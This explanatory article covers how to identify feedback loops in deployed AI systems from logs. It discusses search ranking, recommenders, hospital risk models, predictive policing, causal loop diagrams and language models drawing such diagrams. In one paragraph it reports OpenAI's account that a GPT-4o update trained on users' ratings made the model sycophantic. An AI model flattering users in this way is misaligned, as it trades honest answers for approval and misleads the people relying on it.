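# Identifying feedback loops in deployed AI systems from observational data

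## What is a feedback loop between a model, its users and its training data?

A feedback loop occurs in a deployed AI system when a model's output influences its own later output, usually through people's responses. The model scores or recommends something, people respond, and the recorded responses become inputs to the next prediction or training data for the next version of the model. Recommender systems, credit scoring, predictive policing and chatbots can contain such loops.

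*Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager et al., 2013) gives a simplified example from web search. A search engine trains a classifier (a model that sorts items into categories) to predict whether a search result is "newsy", meaning relevant to people who want to read the news. In the historical data, newsy results had high click-through rates (the share of people who saw a result and clicked on it), so the classifier learns to treat a high click-through rate as a sign of news. Once the classifier is live, the engine displays high-scoring results prominently. These results then get more clicks, which raises their click-through rates and their next newsiness scores, so the engine features them even more. This could happen even to a result that isn't news, such as a recipe.

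Each causal step in a loop is a link. In the search example, the three links run from score to promotion, from promotion to clicks, and from clicks to the next score. The classifier doesn't change in this loop, because clicks affect the next score through the click-through rate, which the classifier takes as input. If engineers later train a new classifier on the click records, the old classifier's promotions also influence the new classifier. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey, describes this longer loop through retraining in three stages: users produce data, the data train a model, and the model serves results to users.

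### Unrolling the cycle

In the example, scores cause clicks and clicks cause scores without paradox, because each effect comes after its cause. Monday's score causes Monday's promotion, which causes Monday's clicks, which enter Tuesday's score. With retraining, the sequence is longer. The model's output affects user behaviour, which is recorded as data, and the model retrained on that data produces the next output.

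In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) apply this idea to advertising on Microsoft's search engine, Bing. They reason that a causal graph cannot contain cycles because causes precede effects. Their basic model describes one search page, from the user's query through the choice of ads to clicks and revenue. To represent feedback, they link copies of this model, one for each page the same user sees. The ads on one page, and the user's clicks on them, influence what the user wants at the next query.

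Unrolling leaves analysts with a single data point, because the full history of a search engine, with every page linked to later pages, amounts to one trial. Analysts get around this by dividing the history into repeated units, such as single pages, and assuming that the outcome of one does not affect the others. Bottou and colleagues call this an isolation assumption. Because it removes the arrows along which feedback travels, they advise analysts to state it openly and to keep measuring quantities, such as ad relevance, that would reveal its failure. Feedback can also be too slow to show up in a short log. Bing served thousands of pages a second, each with a tiny influence on one user's satisfaction, and the accumulated effect took weeks to become measurable, so a log covering one day could miss it entirely.

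Other loops are much faster. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has reported that it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of its code-suggestion model and collect users' reactions for the next training step.

### What a log can settle

The search engine's log lists each result with its score, position and clicks. This is observational data, meaning a record of a system in ordinary use, where no one assigned outputs at random for a study. Suppose promoted results in the log get more clicks than the rest. Promotion may be the cause, but the pattern may also come from a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them move together even if neither affects the other. For example, a breaking news event raises newsiness scores, which leads to more promotion, and it also raises clicks.

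A hypothetical example shows how misleading this can be. Half of all results concern a breaking event. People click on those 20% of the time and on the others 5% of the time, wherever the engine places them. The engine promotes 90% of the event results and 10% of the others. The log then shows a click-through rate of 18.5% for promoted results and 6.5% for unpromoted ones, even though promotion has no effect on clicks.

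An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of what would normally determine it. Under the intervention written do(promotion = yes), the engine promotes every result, whatever its score. In the equations of Bottou and colleagues, this means replacing the formula for one variable with a constant and leaving the other formulas unchanged. With the invented figures, the click-through rate is 12.5%, the average of 20% and 5%, under both do(promotion = yes) and do(promotion = no), so the apparent effect of promotion disappears.

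Sometimes an analyst can work out the result of an intervention without performing it. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the available kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it. If the log records which results concern the event, and no other confounder exists, the effect of promotion is identifiable, because the analyst can compare promoted with unpromoted results separately for those that concern the event and those that don't. If the engine instead promotes every result that scores above 0.7 and none that scores lower, no log, however long, will contain an unpromoted result with a score of 0.9. The effect on such results is then not identifiable without a further assumption. An analyst who assumes that results just below and just above 0.7 are otherwise alike can recover the effect near 0.7, but learns little about the effect at 0.9.

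The same problem arises for the loop as a whole. Wager and colleagues define feedback as a difference between two predictions:

feedback = ŷₜ₊₁[ŷₜ] − ŷₜ₊₁[∅]

Here ŷₜ₊₁ is the model's prediction in the next period, and the brackets show what the model published in the current one. The first term is the prediction the model makes next, and the second is the prediction it would have made if it had never published anything. Logs contain only the first term. Today's and tomorrow's predictions nearly always correlate strongly, since most news pages are still news pages the next day. Wager and colleagues stress that this correlation does not imply a causal effect. Their test intervenes by adding small random noise to live predictions.

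### Five places where a decision can return

In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) treat automated decision-making as a pipeline. A person from some population enters with real characteristics, and the system measures features that are imperfect proxies for them. A model trained on past cases turns the features into a prediction, a rule turns the prediction into a decision, and an outcome is observed later. They name each of their five loops after the part of the pipeline that the decision changes.

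| Loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who enters the system | A speech recogniser works badly for non-native speakers, who stop using it, so new recordings come mostly from native speakers |
| Individual | The person's real characteristics | A news recommender shifts a reader's political opinion |
| Feature | The measured inputs to the model | A lender approves a loan, the borrower repays it, and the borrower's credit score rises |
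| Outcome | The result that the model tries to predict | A prediction of default leads to a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely |
| Model | The data for training or testing the model | An employer learns about the skills of the applicants it hired and of no one else |

The news classifier contains a feature loop, because promoting a result changes its click-through rate, which is the classifier's input. There would also be an individual loop if steady exposure made readers more interested in news, and a sampling loop if readers who dislike news moved to another search engine. If engineers retrained the classifier with clicks as the label for "newsy", promotion would change the label too, creating an outcome loop. Collecting labels only for promoted results would create a model loop. Pagan and colleagues note that all five types can operate at once in lending, so a study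 that rules out one type has not ruled out the others.

Retraining alone does not create a model loop. If every case enters the training data regardless of the system's decision, the data set grows, but the decisions do not affect which cases it includes. An effect on outcomes is not enough either. If a lender's high rates cause defaults, that harmful effect becomes a feedback loop only if someone uses those defaults as data, for example to retrain the model.

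Some feedback loops arise because people respond strategically to a model. For example, a loan applicant may open several credit lines to improve the features that the lender measures, without becoming any better able to repay. Other loops need hardly any reaction from users. A language model's training data can include text that earlier models wrote. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reduces this mechanism to one equation, Pₜ₊₁ = Qₜ, where Qₜ is the mixture of real and model-written text used for training and Pₜ₊₁ is the next model's word predictions. The equation describes the idealised case of unlimited data. Some researchers worry that this loop could cause model collapse, in which models lose rare content and then quality.

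### Loops that reinforce and loops that correct

A self-reinforcing loop amplifies a disturbance, as when a chance rise in a newsiness score leads to a further rise. A self-correcting loop counteracts the disturbance. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, contrast two hospital models. One predicts death, and a high score can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies. The other predicts early readmission, and a high score leads to follow-up care that prevents it.

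In the simplest loops, the strength of the feedback is the product of the link strengths around the loop, called the loop gain. In the linear case that Wager and colleagues analyse, one extra point of score raises the click-through rate by γ, and the click-through rate has weight w in the next score, so one extra point today adds w × γ points tomorrow. With a gain of 0.4, a result that would score 0.30 without feedback scores 0.30, then 0.42, then 0.468, and eventually settles at 0.30 / (1 − 0.4) = 0.50. With a gain of −0.4, it settles near 0.21. With a gain of 1 or more, the score climbs until something outside the linear model stops it.

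So a self-reinforcing loop does not have to grow without limit. In this loop, which moves in steps, a gain of 0.4 is positive and the scores still settle. Pagan and colleagues write that positive feedback, the engineers' term for self-reinforcement, is guaranteed to make a linear system unstable, which is too strong for a loop of this kind. They are right that self-correction does not guarantee stability, because at a gain of −1.2 each correction would overshoot by more than the last.

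A loop can also reduce a bias. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommender that decides whether to show an item to each of 1,000 users in two groups. In one run, the groups were equally interested in the item, but the system initially underestimated one group's interest by 0.2 on a 0-to-1 scale. A feature loop fed accurate new information back into the estimates, and after 50,000 steps the bias had almost vanished. In another run, with a sampling loop, users who did not receive the recommendation left, and their replacements tended to come from whichever group was larger. The group that was initially less interested in the item shrank from 504 users to 89. The researchers built these loops into the simulation, so the results show what a loop can do but are not evidence that a particular platform has one.

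### Why detection matters

An undetected loop distorts measured accuracy. If doctors withdraw treatment from patients with a high predicted risk of death, the deaths that follow count as correct predictions. Follow-up care has the opposite effect on the readmission model. Each flagged patient it keeps out of hospital looks like a false alarm, and a model retrained on those records will underestimate the risk to patients who don't get that care. Ordinary testing on a fixed data set does not expose either problem. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, cite an earlier survey in which 115 of 127 studies tested their methods offline, without updating the model.

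Feedback loops also complicate retraining, the usual remedy for drift, which is change over time in the process that generates the data. Intrinsic drift happens whether or not a model is in use, as when a hospital's patients grow older, and retraining on recent records is a sensible response. Performative drift comes from performative prediction, meaning prediction that changes the distribution of the data it predicts, so a retrained model may shift the data again as soon as it goes live. Engineers who cannot tell intrinsic from performative drift may keep retraining in response to a change that their own system is producing.

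A feedback loop may leave someone with a loan at a ruinous interest rate or without medical treatment. If they default or die as a result, the records appear to confirm the model's prediction. The European Union's AI Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, mentions feedback loops in connection with biased data that could lead to unlawful discrimination.

### One link or a closed loop

A study may show one link in a feedback loop, such as the effect of promotion on clicks, and leave the rest to inference. As a standard of evidence, a loop is closed when researchers have shown every link or the whole path from output back to output. Control engineers use "closed loop" more loosely, for any system whose output feeds back into it.

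In the search example, two of the three links are easy to establish. The engine's code shows how scores determine promotions, and the classifier's weights show how clicks affect the next score. The effect of promotion on clicks depends on human behaviour, so establishing it requires causal evidence. The three links must also hold for the same sites to form a loop. Suppose promotion raises clicks only for little-known sites, but the classifier ignores click-through rates for those sites because they have too few visits. Both effects exist on average, but no site is subject to both, so there is no feedback loop.

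OpenAI reported that its April 25, 2025 update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes may together have made the model more sycophantic, or too eager to please. The report documents a link from users' reactions to training, but establishing a feedback loop would also require evidence that the model's altered answers changed later ratings, and that those ratings changed a later model.

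*Human-AI Coevolution* (2023) asserts that interactions between users and recommenders always create a feedback loop. This is a fair description of the loop's structure, since recommenders learn from users' choices, but it doesn't establish how strong the loop is. If any link in the loop has almost no effect, the loop's gain is also close to zero. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) therefore asks researchers to study how users and recommenders influence each other, and to measure the outcomes again each time the recommender is retrained.

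## How are possible loops mapped before any data are analysed?

Before analysts search a log for feedback, they need a list of the loops that could exist. They can make this list by drawing a causal loop diagram, in which words stand for variables and signed arrows show which variable affects which. The diagram records what people believe about the system, so analysts later need evidence to establish whether any of its loops is closed.

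Causal loop diagrams come from system dynamics, a method of modelling organisations and other complex systems through their feedback. *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?* (Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues, 2025) traces the field to work that Jay Forrester published in 1961. A standard textbook, John Sterman's *Business Dynamics* (2000), uses chickens as an example. More chickens lay more eggs, which hatch into more chickens. More chickens also attempt more road crossings, so traffic kills more of them, which reduces the number of chickens.

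### Arrows, signs and delays

A plus sign on an arrow from X to Y means that a rise in X makes Y higher than it would otherwise have been, and a fall in X makes Y lower. A minus sign means that Y moves the opposite way. Beginners often misread the plus sign as "increase". Fewer chickens lay fewer eggs, so the arrow from chickens to eggs has a plus sign even when both numbers are falling.

Some authors write "s" for same and "o" for opposite instead. In The Systems Thinker's *Fine-Tuning Your Causal Loop Diagrams*, Sterman recommends plus and minus because the letters don't work for quantities that accumulate. For example, if a hospital adds fewer new patient records to a training set this year than last year, the training set still grows, so the two quantities do not move in the same direction. But the training set is smaller than it would otherwise have been, so a plus sign is correct.

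Following a small rise around a loop shows whether the loop is reinforcing or balancing. Each minus sign reverses the direction of the change. With an even number of minus signs, including zero, the reversals cancel out and the rise comes back as a further rise, so the loop is reinforcing. With an odd number, the rise comes back as a fall, so the loop is balancing. The loop through eggs has no minus signs and is reinforcing, while the loop through road crossings has one and is balancing.

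Modellers also mark the arrows whose effects are delayed. A delay in a balancing loop can make the correction overshoot, so the system oscillates before it settles or never settles.

Each arrow should stand for a single effect. In Sterman's example, a higher price brings in more money per unit sold but usually reduces the number of units sold, so one arrow from price to revenue would have no definite sign. The solution is to draw both paths.

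### Two loops around a hospital risk score

Imagine a hospital that uses a model to predict which patients will develop a blood clot. Each year, engineers retrain the model on the hospital's latest records. When a group of patients has a high score, doctors prescribe more blood thinners, which prevent clots. Staff also order more scans for these patients, so they find and record clots that they would otherwise have missed. The diagram has two loops:

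- **Treatment:** score → (+) blood thinners → (−) clots → (+) recorded clots → (+, after a year) score
- **Recording:** score → (+) scans → (+) recorded clots → (+, after a year) score

The treatment loop has one minus sign, so it is balancing and pulls a high score down. The recording loop has no minus signs, so it is reinforcing and pushes a high score up. The diagram doesn't show which loop is stronger.

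Suppose, for example, that 12% of a group would develop clots if no one used the model, and that staff would record half of those clots. The first model learns from those records and gives the group a score of 6%. The diagram fits both hospitals below, but the links differ in strength between them.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the clot rate for each point of score | 1 point | 0.2 points |
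| Rise in the share of clots recorded for each point of score | 2 points | 5 points |
| Score in the first four years | 6.0%, 3.7%, 4.8%, 4.3% | 6.0%, 8.6%, 9.6%, 9.9% |
| Score after it settles | 4.4% | 10.0% |
| True clot rate after the score settles | 7.6% | 10.0% |

In Hospital A, the score swings mainly because it affects treatment. A low score leads doctors to prescribe fewer blood thinners, which causes more clots and a higher score the next year. In Hospital B, the score changes mainly because it affects which clots are recorded. It rises by two thirds even though the true clot rate falls from 12% to 10%, so anyone who saw only the records would think patients were getting sicker.

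To find out which loop is stronger, the hospital would have to measure:

- how much an extra point of score changes the use of blood thinners
- how many clots the extra blood thinners prevent in these patients
- what share of clots staff record at each level of the score, which the hospital could learn by scanning a random sample of patients regardless of their scores
- how far a change in recorded clots moves the retrained score
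- how long each of these effects takes.

*LoopX* (2019) shows that software can calculate which loop dominates at each moment, but the software does this by simulating a model that already has equations.

The result also depends on how much the people drawing the diagram include. Fybish and Susnjak point out that patients who know a high score brings extra care might exaggerate their symptoms. If the clot model used reported symptoms and patients wanted the extra care, this exaggeration would add another reinforcing loop.

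### Where the arrows come from

Modellers get their arrows from interviews, documents and group sessions in which people who know the system draw it together. In 2012, Kim and Andersen published a systematic procedure for written material such as interview transcripts. According to *From text to map* (Hosseinichimeh, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024), the analyst finds themes in the text, identifies variables and causal claims, turns each claim into words and arrows, and then merges and generalises the results. The analyst keeps a link from every arrow to the passage behind it. The procedure is rigorous but takes a lot of work.

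Who helps draw the map matters as much as the procedure. Forrester held that modellers needed first-hand knowledge, gained by living and working where people make the decisions. Schoenberg and colleagues also cite Martin and others, who argued in 2020 that leaving the causal knowledge of people with experience of a system out of a machine learning model is a form of bias, and that participatory modelling can reduce it. In the hospital, a data scientist might draw the treatment loop from the model's stated purpose and miss the extra scans, which any nurse on the ward could describe.

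For a deployed AI system, documentation can support some of the arrows. *Towards Safe ML-Based Systems in Presence of Feedback Loops* (Biswas, She and Kang, 2023) diagrams a loop around NarxCare, software that gives US doctors and pharmacists a score from 0 to 999 for a patient's risk of opioid overdose. The diagram has no plus or minus signs, but they are easy to add. A higher score can lead a doctor to prescribe less (minus), and a smaller prescription can leave the patient in more pain (minus). More pain can send the patient to other doctors (plus), and visits to more doctors raise the score (plus). The two minus signs cancel, so the loop is reinforcing, and it can end with providers refusing to treat someone in pain.

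Some of these arrows are better supported than others. NarxCare's own description of its inputs supports the arrow from visits to score. The arrows that run through doctors and patients rest mainly on examples and argument. The paper is a position paper and does not estimate how many patients complete the loop.

*Artificial intelligence and the transformation of higher education institutions* (2024) presents a diagram of how adopting AI affects universities as whole institutions. The researchers took the variables and links from the literature and their own expertise, then asked other experts for feedback. The feedback checks whether informed people find the diagram plausible, but it doesn't measure any of the links.

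Readers can't always tell where the arrows in a published diagram came from. Jalali and Beaulieu (2023), in *Strengthening a weak link*, checked whether 72 articles explained their methods and identified the source of each link. They note that researchers have examined the transparency of these diagrams less closely than that of quantitative models.

### Diagrams drawn by language models

Large language models can now do much of the drawing of causal loop diagrams, because they are good at turning plain causal sentences into arrows. Schoenberg and colleagues tested 11 models on sentences about made-up nouns, in the form "the more X there are, the fewer Y there are", so that the models couldn't rely on prior knowledge. They also tested whether models followed instructions, such as a limit on the number of loops. The best model, GPT-4.5-preview, passed 92.9% of the 42 tests. GPT-4o found every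 link but failed 14 tests on signs alone, because it mislabelled positive links when the sentence described a decrease. One wrong sign turns a reinforcing loop into a balancing one. Liu and Keith (2025) found in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Causal Loop Diagram Generation* that, on simple textbook examples, carefully prompted models drew diagrams similar in quality to those of experts.

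Loops are harder to map from ordinary prose. Hosseinichimeh and colleagues built a program on GPT-4 Turbo and gave it 20 short passages, each describing a published diagram. On average, it found 59% of the links and 66% of the loops. Most of the links it missed were not in the text, probably because the writers thought them too obvious to mention.

The same team then tried the program on 30 answers that people without training in system dynamics had written about an environmental problem. It found 56% of the links that expert coders had identified. It also agreed with the coders about loops in 83% of cases, but this overstates how well it finds loops, because 25 of the 30 answers contained none. The program found a loop in only two of the other five.

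Models do worst when they have to supply causal knowledge that the text does not spell out. In *BEAMS*, Metcalf and Schoenberg (2026) ran seven models on 53 tests, and the best model scored 88.7% overall. Three of the tests gave the model a short account of a real situation and checked for the links that experts considered essential, with no penalty for extra links. No model passed more than one of these three. In *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants*, Leitch (2026) used the same 53 tests and found three other models that passed two of the three. The result therefore varies by model, and it rests on very few cases. All the models Leitch tested had trouble when one variable affected another through a step that the text left out. They also often added links that didn't belong in tests that limited the size of the diagram.

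In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on 292 whole research papers, each built around one causal loop diagram. They removed the diagram and explicit references to it, told ten language models how many variables to use, and asked them to rebuild it from the text. The average diagram had 25 variables and 37 arrows. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 0.535 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision (how much of the model's output is valid) with recall (how much of the original it recovers). It recovered about 31% of the arrows, counting important ones more heavily. When the researchers supplied the names of all the variables, the best score for arrows was still only 0.55. When the models correctly linked two variables, they almost never reversed the arrow. The test did not cover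 the arrows' plus and minus signs.

Part of the gap may come from the standard of comparison. Between 85% and 90% of the arrows the models drew had some support in the text, but only 17% to 33% matched the published diagram. A long paper supports many more causal claims than its diagram shows, and its authors choose which ones to include according to their purpose. So a low score is evidence that a model failed to reproduce the experts' choices, but not that its other arrows are false. A high score wouldn't show that the experts' diagram is accurate either.

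Stronger models released since then may do better on these tests, but Metcalf and Schoenberg found that newer and more expensive models did not consistently outperform the others. They recommend giving the model a list of variables and suspected loops, which leaves much of the causal thinking to a person.

Asking a language model for the same diagram repeatedly doesn't establish that its links are real. In *Evaluation and Review of Causal Loop Diagrams using Large Language Models*, researchers used a model to generate many diagrams of the causes of power-grid outages and scored each link by how often it appeared. A link the model produces consistently could still reflect a widespread misconception in the training data, so the score is useful for deciding which links an expert should review, but not as a probability that a link is real.

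### From a diagram to a testable model

A structural causal model has an equation for each variable, which gives its value in terms of its direct causes and some random noise. Without the noise, the model behind the two hospitals is:

cₜ = 12 − a × sₜ

rₜ = 0.5 + d × sₜ

sₜ₊₁ = cₜ × rₜ

Here s is the score and c is the true clot rate, both in per cent, r is the share of clots that staff record, and t is the year. Hospital A has a = 1 and d = 0.02, and Hospital B has a = 0.2 and d = 0.05.

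The equations contain several assumptions that are not in the diagram. In them, the score has a linear effect on clots, although blood thinners might help only up to a certain dose. They also multiply the clot rate by the share of clots recorded, whereas the diagram shows only that both raise the number of recorded clots.

The time step matters too. In the example, each new model learns only from the latest year. If each new score were instead the average of the old score and the latest recorded rate, Hospital A's score would fall to 4.4% without swinging.

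Noise determines how large a change must be to distinguish it from chance. If a hospital treats 1,000 such patients a year and expects to record clots in 6% of them, chance alone gives that rate a standard deviation of about 0.75 percentage points. A drop from 6.0% to 5.6% could easily be chance, but a drop to 3.7% would be hard to explain that way.

The model also needs to include unrecorded causes. If the hospital buys a better scanner, staff will find more clots and the retrained score will rise, even if the score has no effect on anyone's behaviour.

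The equations now make testable predictions. Suppose Hospital B keeps retraining its model but shows doctors the original score every year, which is the intervention do(s = 6). The equations predict that the recorded rate will stay at 8.6%, apart from noise, instead of climbing towards 10%. If the rate climbs anyway, something other than this loop is raising it.

Biswas and colleagues propose a general version of this step. Their framework describes the environment as a state, such as patients' pain, prescriptions and pharmacy visits. A transition function determines how each decision changes that state, and a projection function determines which parts of it the model can observe. Pagan and colleagues likewise draw the decision pipeline as blocks that each stand for a function, whereas a causal loop diagram does not specify those functions.

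Computers can convert a full model into a diagram. *Compositional System Dynamics* (2025) gives rules for turning a more detailed system structure diagram into a causal loop diagram. Converting a diagram back into a model requires new information, because many different models share one diagram, as the two hospitals do.

In *The Agentic Leash*, Akash (2026) uses a language model to extract causal claims from a newspaper article about AI by Henry Kissinger and colleagues and build a fuzzy cognitive map, a network that a computer can run step by step. Running the map shows what would follow if the article's claims were true, but it does not test whether they are. *Large Causal Models from Large Language Models* (2025), which also extracts causal graphs from language, accepts that dynamic models would still need human experts and conventional numerical methods to specify, calibrate and validate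 them.

### Belief and evidence

The main criticism of causal loop diagrams is that they record belief rather than evidence. Some practitioners openly accept this. Causal Map, a company that makes software for such diagrams, uses a method in which an arrow can mean only that a stakeholder claims X influences Y. The diagram is then a store of claims with their sources, not a model for prediction. Readers can mistake a neat drawing of a loop for proof that the loop operates. A diagram can also miss a loop that no one has thought of, and Biswas and colleagues warn that even experts may not foresee the harms that feedback can cause.

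Statistical methods have the same problem, because someone has to choose their variables. In the hospital example, the database contains recorded clots but not the clots that staff missed. An algorithm given only the scores and the recorded clots could detect that the two move together, but it could not distinguish better prevention from worse recording. The diagram shows clots and recorded clots separately, so the hospital can see that it needs to measure actual clots, for instance by scanning a random sample of patients, before it draws conclusions from its logs.

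## Why can ordinary logs show a loop that is not there, or hide one that is?

A log can mislead even if it records every variable in the causal loop diagram. When two variables affect each other, their correlation combines both effects, which can cancel out and leave a correlation of zero. Two variables can also be positively correlated without a loop. In addition, ordinary logs often cover only the cases that a model selected, and they record changes in the world without recording what caused them.

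### A loop with two variables

Let X be an item's exposure, meaning how often a recommender shows it, and let Y be its clicks, both measured as differences from the average. Two equations describe the loop:

Y = bX + v

X = aY + u

Here b is the effect of exposure on clicks, and a is the return link, the effect of clicks on exposure. The noise term u stands for everything else that affects exposure, and v for everything else that affects clicks. An editor who features the item raises u, and an attractive headline raises v. In this example, u and v are independent and each has a variance of 1.

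The equations describe the values at which exposure and clicks settle. Suppose b = 0.4 and a = 0.5, and an editor gives an item one extra unit of exposure. That brings 0.4 extra clicks, which bring another 0.2 units of exposure, which bring another 0.08 clicks. Exposure ends up 1.25 units higher and clicks 0.5 higher. If all this happens within a day, a log of daily totals contains only the final values.

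To find out whether clicks affect exposure, an analyst might regress X on Y, which means fitting a straight line that predicts exposure from clicks. The slope of that line is the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of Y. Solving the two equations gives:

X = (u + av) / (1 − ab)

Y = (bu + v) / (1 − ab)

Cov(X, Y) = (a + b) / (1 − ab)²

Var(Y) = (1 + b²) / (1 − ab)²

slope = (a + b) / (1 + b²)

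The analyst wanted a. With b fixed at 0.4, the regression gives these results:

| True return link (a) | Loop gain (ab) | Slope from regressing exposure on clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| −0.4 | −0.16 | 0 |

In the first row, clicks have no effect on exposure, so there is no loop. The slope is still 0.34, because items that an editor features get more exposure and therefore more clicks. An analyst who knows that exposure raises clicks could easily take this slope as proof of a loop. In the second row, there is a loop, but the slope overstates the effect of clicks on exposure by more than half.

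The third row could describe a platform that shows popular items less often to give others a chance. Exposure raises clicks, clicks lower exposure, and the two effects cancel out in the covariance, so the log contains no correlation even though both links are real. Exact cancellation is a coincidence, but near-cancellation can also leave a slope too small to detect. Many algorithms that infer causes from data assume faithfulness, meaning that effects do not cancel.

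A loop can also disappear from a snapshot because of its timing. The equations above hold each item's noise fixed while exposure and clicks settle. Ni (2026) warns in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* that the covariances change if new noise arrives at every step. Suppose exposure and clicks each affect the other one day later, and each day brings new, independent noise. Their same-day covariance must then equal ab times itself, so it is zero in any stable loop. The links appear only when the analyst compares one day with the next.

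### Why more data do not help

In the first row of the table, exposure has a variance of 1, clicks have a variance of 1.16, and their covariance is 0.4. At least four different systems produce exactly these figures:

- Exposure affects clicks (b = 0.4), and clicks do not affect exposure.
- Clicks affect exposure (a = 0.34), and exposure does not affect clicks.
- Each affects the other (a = 0.20 and b = 0.18), so there is a loop.
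- Neither affects the other, and a confounder moves both.

The noise variances differ between these systems, but the analyst doesn't observe the noise. If the noise follows a bell curve, the two variances and the covariance in the log fully describe its pattern. With a longer log, the analyst can estimate these three numbers more precisely but still cannot tell which system produced them, so a and b are not identifiable. If the noise does not follow a bell curve, the log contains more information, which some methods use to recover a and b.

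An intervention avoids this problem. Suppose engineers set each item's exposure at random. The equation for X no longer applies, and the equation for Y becomes Y = bx + v. Under do(X = x), each extra unit of exposure adds 0.4 clicks in all three rows of the table.

Fixing exposure measures only the link from exposure to clicks, because it stops clicks from affecting exposure. To measure a, the engineers would have to set the click counts that the recommender receives and observe how exposure changes. Or they could leave the loop running and add one unit to an item's exposure. With a = 0.5, exposure would rise by 1.25 units, including 0.25 from feedback.

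Economists call this problem simultaneity. Pearl (2014), in *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, recounts how the economist Trygve Haavelmo analysed it in 1943 with two equations like those above. He showed that the coefficient in such an equation is not the slope that a regression finds, and explained its meaning with a hypothetical experiment. People spend more when their incomes rise, and their spending is also part of national income. If the government adjusted its own spending to hold national income at a chosen level, the equation for consumption would predict how much people spend at that level.

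*Causal Analysis after Haavelmo* credits Haavelmo with separating the definition of a causal effect from whether data can identify it. The distinction was slow to catch on. In 1992 the economist Arthur Goldberger and the statistician Nanny Wermuth were still arguing about what a structural coefficient means, and both quoted Haavelmo in support. Pearl thinks both were right, because the coefficient is not a property of the recorded data but does have a meaning as the result of an experiment.

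### Records that exist only where the model looked

Many systems collect data only where a model has directed attention. The best-known example is PredPol, software that used records of past crimes to choose small areas for police to patrol. It is now largely out of use. According to the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), many early programmes ended or changed their design, although police systems now commonly include some form of prediction.

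Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled the problem with an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for neighbourhood A and black balls for neighbourhood B. Each day the police draw a ball to decide where to send their only officer, and then put it back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. Suppose the urn starts with one ball of each colour, and the officer finds a crime on half of all visits to either neighbourhood. The first few days might go like this:

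| Day | Chance of visiting A | Officer visits | Finds a crime | Balls afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | A | Yes | 2 red, 1 black |
| 2 | 67% | A | Yes | 3 red, 1 black |
| 3 | 75% | B | No | 3 red, 1 black |
| 4 | 75% | A | Yes | 4 red, 1 black |

After four days, the log contains three crimes in A and none in B, and the chance of a visit to A has risen to 80%, even though the two neighbourhoods have the same crime rate. In the long run, A's share of the visits settles at a random level. At the start, every share between 0% and 100% was equally likely, so in one out of five cities that start this way, one neighbourhood ends up with more than 90% of the visits.

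If the crime rates differ even slightly, the model goes to an extreme. Ensign and colleagues proved that with rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, the share of patrols sent to B approaches 100%. But the urn can take a very long time to get close to that limit. If it grew at its average rates, patrols that began evenly split would not reach 90% in B until the number of black balls had grown about 30-billion-fold. Until then, early luck can matter more than the difference in crime rates.

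The process is much faster if old records are gradually removed. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland districts using estimates of drug use, and gave each record a 1% chance of disappearing each round. Allocating patrols in proportion to drug use would have sent 56.7% of officers to the first district, but the simulation eventually sent all of them there.

The distortion depends heavily on which crimes enter the data. Residents' calls come in regardless of where officers are. When calls and officers' discoveries had equal weight, the error was smaller but did not disappear. For the same two districts, the researchers' formula for an urn without fading gives a share of about 60%, close to the correct 56.7%. This result assumes that residents everywhere report crimes at the true rate.

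The researchers also found a correction. If police visit A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and the two have equal crime rates, police will discover nine crimes in A for each one in B. Discarding 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B makes the counts equal again. The correction works only if someone has recorded how likely each visit was and if officers find crimes at the true rate wherever they go.

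### What field evidence has added

The urn model shows what could happen. Later simulations have also produced feedback, and Chapman, Grylls and colleagues got biased loops even from completely random crime data. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) reports one run, set in Baltimore, in which patrols began fairly evenly spread and were more concentrated by day 300. Only field data can show how strong such a loop is in a real city.

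Between 2011 and 2013, the Los Angeles police ran a trial in which officers in three divisions were randomly given, each day, a map of target areas drawn by either an algorithm or a human analyst. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) reports about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's areas as in the analysts' areas. The algorithm's areas also had more crime, and their arrests per crime were about the same as in the analysts' areas in two divisions and lower in the third. The ethnic make-up of the people arrested did not differ significantly.

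The trial is good evidence that predictions changed where arrests took place. It did not test the runaway loop, because the algorithm learned from reported burglaries and car crime, not from arrests. Brantingham and colleagues suggest that the outcome could be worse for a system that learned from arrests. Brantingham and Mohler also co-wrote the trial's main report in 2015, and the R Street Institute notes that several of the report's authors had a financial stake in PredPol.

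*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) came closer to measuring the loop. In November 2019, a large US jurisdiction added two types of burglary to the crimes that PredPol used, which changed the areas it sent to officers. PredPol kept generating the old predictions without sending them, so Jabri could compare areas that officers were told to patrol with similar areas that they were not told to patrol. Sending the prediction reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 areas per shift, or nearly 30%. It also raised calls about gunshots by about 0.5 per 1,000, roughly doubling them.

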